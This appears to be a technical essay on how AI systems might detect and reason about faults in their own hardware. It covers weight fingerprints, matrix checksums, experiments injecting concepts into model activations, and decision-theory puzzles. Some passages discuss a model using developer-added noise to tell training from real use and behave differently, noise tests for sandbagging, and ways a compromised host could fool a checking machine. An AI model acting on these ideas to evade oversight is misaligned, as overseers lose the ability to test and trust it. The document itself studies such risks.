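Protecting hardware from physical attackers requires different measures. A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals or coatings to show whether someone has opened it. Banks and certificate authorities go further and keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which can detect an intrusion and erase the keys before anyone reads them. The strictest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for these modules, also requires protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, which attackers use to cause faults.

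Enclosures like these are harder to use for AI. A security module is small and seldom needs attention, while a rack of GPUs gives off a lot of heat and needs regular repairs, so its operators have to open it. Erasing keys protects a model stored in encrypted form, but a seal inspected once a month may reveal an alteration only after the model has been running with it for weeks. Even a perfect enclosure does not stop Rowhammer, because the attacker's program is already running on the hardware inside.

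## Whether a system can notice changes to its own computation

An agent can allow for interference only if something detects it. Christensen's doctor knew to doubt his diagnosis because a nurse told him how long he had been awake. For an AI system, engineers can add checks that compare its stored numbers and calculations with known values, or they can hope the model itself will detect an error. The first approach is older and much better understood.

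### Fingerprints of stored numbers

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the fingerprint's bits, so a damaged file will practically never match the original fingerprint by accident.

A model's weights stay the same while it is in use, so an operator can calculate their fingerprint once from a sound copy and compare against it later. Checking only when the weights load from disk adds very little work, but misses any flip that happens in memory afterwards. Repeated checks take time because all the weights have to be read each time. In the earlier example of a 200-billion-weight model on 32 chips, each chip needs about ten milliseconds to read its share. Checking every second would therefore take at least 1% of each chip's time, and the model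 could run on damaged weights for up to a second.

Working memory is harder to check because it grows with every token. But the serving software stores this cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and a full block should never change. Yamamoto and Matsuura, who simulated bit flips in cached text that many requests share, fingerprint each full block and check the fingerprint whenever a new request reuses the block. If the fingerprint has changed, the software discards the block and recalculates it.

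The check detected all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. But the test ran one request at a time on a machine whose GPU and main processor share memory. On most servers, the software would have to copy about 2.4 megabytes per block out of the GPU for every check.

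A flip can still occur after the check and before the GPU reads the block. It would affect one batch of requests, whereas without the check it could affect every request until the block left the cache. A flip before the software calculates the first fingerprint is worse, because the fingerprint would match the damaged block. The maintainers of the serving software declined to adopt the check because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

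### Checksums on calculations

Like error-correcting memory, a fingerprint cannot reveal that the chip calculated a number wrongly before storing it. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and in 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a cheap way to check it. Take the product

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

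The product's row and column sums can also be worked out from the inputs alone. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives the product's row sums. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the second matrix gives the product's column sums. Suppose a fault turns the 22 into 30.

| Check | Expected from the inputs | Sum in the faulty product |
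|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 | 19 + 30 = 49 |
| Row 2 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 | 43 + 50 = 93 |
| Column 1 | 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 | 19 + 43 = 62 |
| Column 2 | 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72 | 30 + 50 = 80 |

Row 1 and column 2 are both 8 too high, so the wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 8 repairs it.

*FT-BLAS* (2021) points out that, for n-by-n matrices, the work of checking grows with n² and the work of multiplying grows with n³. If n is 4,096, checking the rows alone adds about 0.07% to the arithmetic. Measured overhead is higher. *FT-CNN* (2020) reports 4% to 8% for image-recognition networks.

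*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes a lighter version that compares only the grand total. In the example, the total should be 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, but the entries of the faulty product add up to 142. This check detects the error but doesn't locate it, and it misses errors that cancel, such as one entry 8 too high and another 8 too low.

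The example uses whole numbers, so the sums must agree exactly. Language models mostly use 16-bit floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on an undamaged chip. The check therefore needs a threshold, but the textbook formula for setting one doesn't work for large matrices in bfloat16. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) sets the threshold by measurement instead. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and chose a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications.

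Khosla then flipped bits in the finished products. The check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent, short of the 90% target he had set in advance. It caught none of the 600 cases in which he flipped one to four of the lowest fraction bits. Such flips change a number by at most 3%, which is too small to distinguish from the rounding errors of a whole row.

Small errors still matter if an operator cares about the exact output. When Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the lowest bit of one cached number, about a fifth of the responses changed. *ReaLM* (2025) lets through errors that are too small or too rare to hurt a model's accuracy, to avoid recalculating unnecessarily. This approach suits accidental faults better than attacks, since an attacker may want to change a few answers without lowering average accuracy.

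Checksums have done worse on real defects than on simulated bit flips. Ma and colleagues tried them on their 15 faulty machines, using 32-bit numbers because the 16-bit version raised false alarms on healthy machines. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one machine and rarely or never on the others. The errors may have been too small to detect or occurred outside matrix multiplication. Checking may also have suppressed the errors, because these chips made more errors when they were busier, and checking left them idle more often.

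### Asking the model

A checksum covers only the operation it was designed for, but a model that could detect disturbances in its own processing might catch faults that no engineer had anticipated. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a test of something close to this ability at Anthropic, which first published the work in October 2025.

The experiment alters a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. Lindsey recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models when he asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represents bread. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to one layer's activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial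 counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before writing the word, and then named the concept. A model that had already written the word could have worked out the concept by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded at detecting injected patterns about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually missed weak patterns. Strong ones took over the answer, so that a model injected with "vegetables" might just say that fruits and vegetables are good for it. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied any injection even though its answer clearly showed the effect. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it once replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

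The warning in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes more often with an injection than without, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers swapped words in a model's answer as the model wrote it. The text became more surprising as measured by the internal probabilities of all 19 models, but almost none reported tampering. The models that mentioned the odd word attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

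Several groups have since repeated the injection experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 and also tested a version of Gemma 3 that researchers had modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. The figures for Claude include only answers that named the right concept, while those for the other models include any claim of detection.

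| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusals | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Models seem able to detect more changes than they normally report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected patterns into a 32-billion-weight Qwen model only while it read an earlier part of the conversation, so the model had to detect them from its key-value cache. The model reported only 0.3% of the injections, although its middle layers carried a clear sign of them. The rate rose to 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how a model might sense such a change.

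Training also improves detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes learning a single set of numbers from 400 concepts and adding it to one layer of Gemma 3. This raised detection of 100 other concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. The paper also cites a study by Rivera and Africa, whose trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms but became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

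Even a detector this good would be hard to use for rare faults. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose the rate is only 0.1%, a fault affects one response in a million, and the model detects a fifth of the faults. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every fault it detected. An operator could still use the alarms to decide when to run a more reliable check.

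### What a correct answer shows

Injecting a pattern might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not make the model say yes more often. But in other models, Theia Vogel and others have found that the result depends heavily on the wording, and Godet found that injections made a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model more likely to say yes to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

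Lederman and Mahowald used questions that resembled the real one more closely. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so its answers at those layers prove little. At a layer where the two rates did differ, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, which suggests that the bias explains only part of the effect.

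The research on Gemma gives better evidence against a simple bias because it examined the model's internal features. By default, a group of these features pushes the answer towards no. An injected pattern activates many other features, which suppress the first group and allow a yes. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, a pattern and its reverse both triggered detection. If injections only pushed the answer along a line from no to yes, reversing a pattern that triggered detection should push the answer back to no. The mechanism developed after the model's initial training. Before it developed, the model answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection.

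Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect something but deny that this shows self-monitoring. In Lindsey's experiment, a model could answer correctly by noticing only that something was odd, because this was true in exactly the trials where its activations had been altered. The researchers therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. When they added "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish altered text from altered activations.

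Other results also suggest a general sense that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald found that 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple", whatever the concept was. Correct guesses tended to come later in the answer, after the injected pattern had time to influence the text.

Whether detection counts as introspection matters little for catching hardware faults. Singh and colleagues note that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large could be reliable without any self-monitoring, and it would still be useful to an engineer. Their experimental result matters more, because an agent that confuses a strange prompt with a change to its computation cannot tell deception from interference, so it does not know whether discounting the strange input will be enough.

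### How close this comes to a hardware fault

An injected concept shifts thousands of activations together in a direction that is meaningful to the model, at a strength chosen to keep the model coherent. By contrast, a hardware fault such as a bit flip in a weight changes one number. The effect may be negligible, or it may reduce the model's output to gibberish, leaving the model unable to report the fault. When Lindsey injected random patterns into Opus 4.1, they had to be stronger than concepts to have any effect, and the model then noticed only 9 in 100.

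In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used disturbances that carry no meaning. They showed two sentences to each of eight models, which had 8 to 36 billion weights, and disturbed the model's activations on one sentence by adding random noise or setting some activations to zero. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Every model reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

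When asked which sentence was about animals, the models still answered correctly over a wide range of disturbance strengths, so the disturbance did not merely draw them towards one sentence. For most models, the disturbed sentences were also not simply less probable as text. When judging a single sentence, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of undisturbed cases. At the highest strength that left the models able to answer simple questions, most reported a disturbance in at least 66% of cases with zeroed activations and at least 96% of cases with noise.

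Of these experiments, this one is the closest to random hardware errors, but real errors are rarely confined to one sentence of a prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer for a whole sentence and left the rest of the prompt alone, so the model had a clean sentence for comparison and answered the question with sound computation. A damaged weight would affect both sentences and the question. Because the damage would always be present, the model would also have no record of its normal activations.

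A model that notices disturbances to its computation could also notice the ones its developers cause. Developers sometimes add noise to a model's weights to check whether it is deliberately underperforming, and some zero out random activations during training. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model could use these changes to tell training from real use and behave differently in each.

### A checker on the same hardware

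There is a simple argument that no self-check can be enough. Every self-check ends in a verdict, and some physical change would turn the verdict "faulty" into "sound". A second program could check the first, but a physical change could alter its verdict too.

This proves that no self-check catches every possible fault. It does not show that self-checks fail often, which depends on how likely one fault is to damage both the work and the check. Let p be the chance of a fault, d the share of faults that a working check catches, and c the chance that the fault also disables the check. The chance of an undetected fault is then

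$$p\,[1-d(1-c)]$$

Suppose p is one in 1,000 and d is 99%. If the check never fails along with the work (c = 0), the rate of undetected faults is one in 100,000. The rate rises to about one in 50,000 if c is 1%, and to about one in 2,000 if c is 50%. In that last case, even raising d to 100% would hardly lower the rate. Past a certain point, engineers therefore gain more by making the check independent than by making it more sensitive.

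A single machine can run some checks on itself, such as comparing its weights with a stored fingerprint. The weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up 16 gigabytes and the fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a random flip is 500 million times more likely to hit the weights. A flip in the fingerprint would cause a false alarm rather than hide a fault, which is how a good check fails wherever possible. Khosla's software at first missed faults because of an ordinary programming mistake. The largest errors produced results that were not finite numbers, and a simple comparison with the threshold counted them as passes. In some tests, this hid up to 14% of the faults.

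A model's report on itself is much less independent, because the same weights and chips produce both the answer and the report. Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such a report can be wrong. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally replied that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. In effect, Claude was comparing what it had said with what it had been about to say, and Lindsey had altered both.

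Separate hardware reduces c for accidents, although two machines may still share a design defect or a software bug. With enough independence, engineers can make undetected accidents as rare as their budget allows. The second machine can repeat just a sample of the work. If a fault changes a fifth of a model's responses, as the lowest-bit flips in the cache did, a machine that repeats 1% of requests would find a mismatch after the model has handled about 500 requests on average, provided that healthy machines give identical results.

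Using a second machine to check the first makes a deliberate attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The attacker has to compromise both machines or find a weakness they share, though deceiving the second machine may be enough. If the second machine fingerprints a copy of the weights sent by the first, a compromised host can send an unaltered copy and keep running the altered one. Comparing outputs avoids this problem, but if the attacker has changed the model's behaviour only for a rare trigger, the sampled outputs may never include it.

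## How to compare actions when one's own hardware may have failed

No check catches every fault, so an agent sometimes has to act without knowing whether its hardware is sound. To choose well, it has to compare what would happen if it took each action. This is easy for Alexei, who is outside the game he plays. But Emmy is a robot inside her world, and if she understands her own machinery well enough to foresee her choice, she has to ask what would happen if she did something she knows she will not do.

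### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how self-knowledge can break ordinary methods of reasoning, such as conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, so calculating the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 means dividing zero by zero.

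Logic does no better. Suppose an agent knows its own program and the rules of its world, and searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Such a proof seems impossible, but this sentence, P, gives a reason for doubt: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0."

If the agent can prove P, it takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem (1955) states that a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Thinking for longer will not correct the mistake,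 because the proof is valid.

Agents that learn from experience can make the same mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that gets its probabilities from a simulated market, where traders bet on statements. A rich trader can bet that the agent would get almost nothing if it took the $10. The agent believes the market and takes the $5, so the market cancels the bet. The trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

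Uncertainty about hardware seems to keep an agent from dividing by zero when it conditions on an action. Even an agent that knows its program perfectly cannot know its chips perfectly, and a fault might make it take either bill, so every action keeps some probability. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* formally requires the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, whatever the hidden state of the world. It also allows the environment to modify the agent's algorithm, so that the agent does something it did not plan.

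Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often does not help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Avoiding division by zero also does not guarantee a sensible answer. If the agent would take the $10 only because of a fault, then when it considers taking the $10, it evaluates a world in which it is broken.

### An act that only a damaged agent would choose

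This is what goes wrong in the story of the agent that always takes the left path because only a cosmic ray could make it go right. Nate Soares gave a version with numbers in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. An agent can take $100 or $1. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and make it do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it must also pay $1,000 for treatment. The agent believes it will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits it.

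If the agent evaluates each act by conditioning on it, the values are

$$V(\text{take }100)=100-1000=-900,\qquad V(\text{take }1)=1$$

The agent takes the $1, as it expected to. Experience will not correct it, because it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it.

Now suppose the agent conditions on what it intends instead. Let p be the chance that a ray swaps its choice. Then

$$V(\text{intend }100)=(1-p)\cdot 100+p\,(1-1000)=100-1099p$$

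$$V(\text{intend }1)=(1-p)\cdot 1+p\,(100-1000)=1-901p$$

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the opposite action from the one it intends. Intending to take the $100 then has an expected value 99(1 − 2p) dollars higher than intending to take the $1, so it is better whenever p is below one half. If p is one in a million, the expected values are almost exactly $100 and $1. If p is above one half, the agent should intend the opposite of what it wants, like a driver whose steering is reversed.

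The payoffs are the same in both calculations, but the agent holds different things fixed. When it conditions on its act, it assumes that it intends to take the $1, so only a ray could explain its taking the $100. When it conditions on its intention, any ray would strike afterwards and is equally likely whichever option it intends, so the $1,000 counts equally against both.

An agent that conditions on acts need not go wrong if it is unsure what it will intend. If it gives probability q to intending the $100, the chance that a ray has hit it, given that it takes the $100, is

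$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

With p at one in a million, taking the $1 is worth about $1 in every row below.

| Chance of intending the $100 | Chance of a hit, given that it takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | −$400 |
| 9 in a million | 10% | $0 |
| 10 in a million | 9.1% | $9 |
| 100 in a million | 1% | $90 |

The agent chooses correctly if it thinks a sound decision to take the $100 is at least a little over nine times as likely as a ray. It chooses wrongly only if it is almost certain beforehand that it will take the $1, but an agent that can predict itself may well be that certain. Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence, so it could make the same mistake.

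Estimates for very unlikely acts are also unreliable for a more general reason. *Musings on Exploration* points out that calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the condition, which magnifies errors when that probability is small. If the agent thinks an act has a one-in-a-million chance, an error of one in a million in its other estimates can change the answer completely.

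### Causes and symptoms

*Sequential Extensions* gives formulas that show exactly where causal and evidential theory part. Let s be a hidden state, such as whether a ray has hit the agent, and let e be what the agent experiences after act a. The two theories predict e by

$$P_{\text{evidential}}(e)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),\qquad P_{\text{causal}}(e)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

Evidential and causal theory differ only in the probability of damage, p, which evidential theory updates on the act and causal theory does not. A causal agent therefore values the two acts at 100 − 1000p and 1 − 1000p, and takes the $100 whatever p is. This choice falsifies the claim that it would take the $100 only if a ray hit it. Soares regards this as a strength of causal theory, since the point of running a decision procedure on a machine is to rule out bad outcomes.

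However, this calculation assumes that the agent can perform the act it picks. If a ray reverses its choices more than half the time, an agent that decides to take the $100 will usually end up with the $1. Causal theory gets this case right too if the options are intentions rather than acts, because it then gives the same values as before, 100 − 1099p and 1 − 901p.

The standard argument against evidential theory has the same structure as the cosmic-ray story. In the smoking-lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. The version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns a value of 1,000 to smoking and 1,000,000 to not dying of cancer.

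Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. An evidential agent then values smoking at 207,000 and refraining at 794,000, so it refrains, even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer. It would still refrain if the lesion were only about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers. A causal agent smokes, because smoking adds 1,000 whether or not it has the lesion.

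Ellery Eells defended evidential theory with an argument known as the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, then an agent that notices its own desire (the "tickle") already has all the bad news. Among people with equally strong desires, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain:

$$P(\text{lesion}\mid\text{smoke, desire})=P(\text{lesion}\mid\text{desire})$$

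An evidential agent that knows its desires can therefore smoke. Critics have used models of deliberation to argue that this defence fails. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger answers that it works for some deliberative processes, given an adequate account of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) extends Huttegger's approach to unstable decisions and finds that, under a plausible account of the tickle, it gives no firm answer for them. In the title's example, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in and waits there. As soon as the traveller leans towards one city, the other looks safer.

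The tickle defence does not straightforwardly solve the cosmic-ray problem, because an agent that can detect its own intention before it acts will favour whichever intention it already has. If it intends to take the $100, then taking the $100 shows that no ray has hit it, while taking the $1 would show that one had. It therefore values taking the $100 at 100 and taking the $1 at −999, and keeps its intention. If it intends to take the $1, the values are −900 and 1, so it keeps that intention too.

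A fault in the agent's reasoning is a further difficulty because the agent itself would have to notice it, and Claude missed most of the patterns that Lindsey injected into its activations.

### Forced exploration and the troll

Designers can make sure an agent has evidence about every action by forcing it to try each one occasionally. This is called epsilon-exploration, where epsilon (ε) is the small probability of trying an action regardless of its estimated value. In the cosmic-ray example, the agent would sometimes take the $100 while its hardware is undamaged and find that nothing bad happens. By the same arithmetic as in the table, ε needs to be only about nine times the chance of a ray. With exploration, the market-based agent in *Two Major Obstacles* also learns to take the $10 nearly all the time.

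Exploration is dangerous if a single mistake cannot be undone. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's source code with random bits. The paper favors an agent that, like AIXI, explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, and that lets a human choose whenever it suspects a trap.

Another problem is that an action can have different consequences when an agent takes it at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy would not get the job. So the agent could wrongly conclude from exploration that stealing is a good policy.

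*Two Major Obstacles* has a similar example in which the agent gets a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor cannot foresee exploration, so each time the agent explores, it finds that the $10 pays more and the prediction stays the same. It learns to take the $10 and loses the large reward.

*Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which exploration does not help. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason if its logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove contradictions. The agent searches for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

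The agent can reason as follows. Suppose I cross despite having proved that crossing yields a utility of −10. I would cross only if I had also proved a higher utility for crossing. I would then have proved two contradictory utilities, so the troll would blow up the bridge and I would get −10. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it does not cross.

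An agent that reasons with provability alone might be right not to cross, since it cannot prove that its logic is consistent. But an agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross, even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion. It should be able to risk such a small loss for a gain of 10, but because of the proof it is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. If the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by exploring, a learning agent may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

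*Troll Bridge* calls this the real smoking lesion. The agent avoids an action because taking it would be a sign of insanity, just as an evidential agent avoids smoking because it would be a sign of a lesion. In a reply to a reader, the author compares this to chess. A player who assumes that only a mad person would make a certain move expects to play terribly afterwards, and so rejects the move without examining it. The player should work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is mad.

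*Musings on Exploration* considers the troll an unfair test because it punishes the experiments an agent needs to learn what causes what. Some version of the troll would defeat almost any method of exploration, and might defeat people too if it blew up the bridge whenever they felt like trying something unusual. The objection is reasonable, but it does not improve the agent's reasoning. The practical risk is probably small, since an ordinary reinforcement learner does not look for proofs about itself and will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

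### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative to causal and evidential decision theory, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An agent following it asks which output of that function would have the best results. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. If two agents run the same decision function, each can similarly treat its choice as settling what both will do. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent following the theory smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function.

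It also takes the $100. If its function outputs "take the $100", the agent gets $100 unless a ray interferes, so the values are again 100 − 1099p and 1 − 901p.

Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory when an agent has copies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A functional agent cooperates, unlike a causal one.

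Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a cosmic ray could make one calculator give a different answer from another, which weakens the link between them without destroying it. Suppose a fault reverses the twin's choice with probability f. To a functional agent, cooperating is worth 1,000,000(1 − f), and defecting is worth 1,000(1 − f) + 1,001,000f. Cooperating is better as long as f is below 49.95%, so it can be the better choice even when the hardware is imperfect.

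A fault can also replace the function rather than reverse its output. Suppose that, with probability p, damage has left the agent running some other program. The original function's output makes no difference in that case, so the case doesn't affect how the actions compare, however large p is. That is the right result for the $100, but it would be alarming in Aisha's case, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, because she has good reason to act differently if she is probably impaired.

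Functional decision theory can recommend caution to a pilot who may be impaired only if she would still follow part of the same procedure when impaired, such as a rule to descend whenever the altimeter reads above a certain height. Similarly, a rule to stop when errors accumulate is useful for a computer only if the computer would still execute it when damaged.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has explained how to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. If the function outputs "take the $100", then "the function outputs 'take the $1'" is mathematically false. As in the five-and-ten problem, anything follows from a falsehood in ordinary mathematics, including that the agent would get a million dollars for taking the $1.

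Soares replies that any deterministic agent has to consider impossible outcomes, since it will take only one of the actions it compares, and that the question is which ones to consider. He concedes that there is still no general method for working out what would follow from them.

Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary possibility. This is enough for the cosmic-ray problem, where the agent only has to suppose that it intends one thing or another. The problem therefore gives no reason to prefer functional decision theory to causal decision theory, since an agent following either one takes the $100. The case for functional decision theory has to rest on problems involving copies and predictors.

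Schwarz thinks it is absurd to follow functional decision theory when you are being blackmailed. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict refusal will usually leave you alone. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so paying $1 is obviously better than ruin.

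Under the theory, whether to pay depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, but threatens people who would refuse only by mistake, with probability r. A policy of paying costs $1, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × r on average. Refusing is better only if r is below one in a million, and hardly any real predictor is that reliable. If the payment were large enough, though, refusing would be better even against a blackmailer who often made mistakes, and the disagreement with Schwarz would remain.

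### Decisions in several steps

*Sequential Extensions* finds two natural versions of evidential decision theory for agents that act repeatedly. An action-evidential agent treats only the action it is about to take as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats everything it plans to do later as evidence. Causal decision theory has only one version, because deciding to intervene later gives the agent no evidence about the present.

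In the paper's example, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is not infected, and sees less reason to visit the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't get this evidence until it meets a kitten, so it prefers to visit the doctor.

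The same thing could happen with maintenance. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of a hidden fault that will reduce its utility by 10 in the next hour, and an inspection that would find and repair the fault would reduce its utility by 4. Later in the day, the robot will choose between its assigned route and a detour. The assigned route is better for it whether or not it has the fault. Sound robots take the assigned route 80% of the time, and faulty ones take it 20% of the time.

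An action-evidential or causal robot expects to lose 5 without the inspection, so it accepts a loss of 4 to be inspected. A policy-evidential robot plans to take the assigned route and treats that plan as evidence against a fault, which lowers its estimate of the chance of one to 20%. It then expects to lose 2 without the inspection, so it skips it. But a faulty robot can make the same plan and then fail to carry it out, so making the plan should not lower the robot's estimate.

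### When impairment is the better choice

An agent should not always rule out an action just because it looks irrational, since it can be rational to impair one's own reasoning. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that a robber wants the gold in your safe and threatens to shoot your children one by one until you hand it over. If you give in, he will probably kill you all anyway so that nobody can identify his car. If you refuse, he will probably kill a child to prove that he means it.

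You have a drug that will make you very irrational for a short time. You drink it, and soon you are begging the robber to kill the children you love. Threats no longer work on you, so he can only flee, and he has less reason to kill you because you seem unlikely to remember his car. You might hurt someone before the police arrive, but you have no gun, so that risk is small compared with the danger you were in.

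Parfit concludes that it is rational to take the drug, although what you do under its influence is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) rejects this for the same kind of reason. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among those with ideas similar to theirs, and they say that a functional agent needs no binding commitments. But a robber who can see his victim staggering around the room cannot see which decision theory the victim follows. Unless the robber could predict the victim's choices, a functional agent might need the drug too.

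Parfit's case differs from the cosmic ray case because the choice causes the impairment instead of possibly resulting from it. An agent should count damage that an action would do to its hardware like any other consequence, but it should be more careful about counting damage that the action would only reveal.

### From decision to action

Each theory depends on an assumption about how the agent's decision leads to its action, and hardware faults can make any of these assumptions false.

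| Approach | What the agent compares | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | Acts, as evidence | A sound decision is a more likely cause of each act than a fault |
| Evidential theory with the tickle defence | Acts, given its known desires and beliefs | A fault affects the act only through states that the agent can detect |
| Causal theory | Acts or intentions, by their effects | The agent controls whatever it is choosing between |
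| Forced exploration | The past results of each act | An act has the same results at random as when the agent chooses it |
| Functional theory | Outputs of its decision function | The hardware usually runs that function, and other outputs have definite consequences |

Conditioning on the intention solved the cosmic-ray problem because the ray struck after the agent had formed its intention, as in the modified-action model. But the ray could strike earlier and corrupt the comparison between $100 and $1. If the agent expects to intend the $100 only when this has happened, it will again value that intention at −900. Causal theory avoids this mistake because a present intention cannot cause past damage, but an agent whose comparison has been corrupted may also get the causal calculation wrong.

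## When an agent has reason to tamper with its own reward

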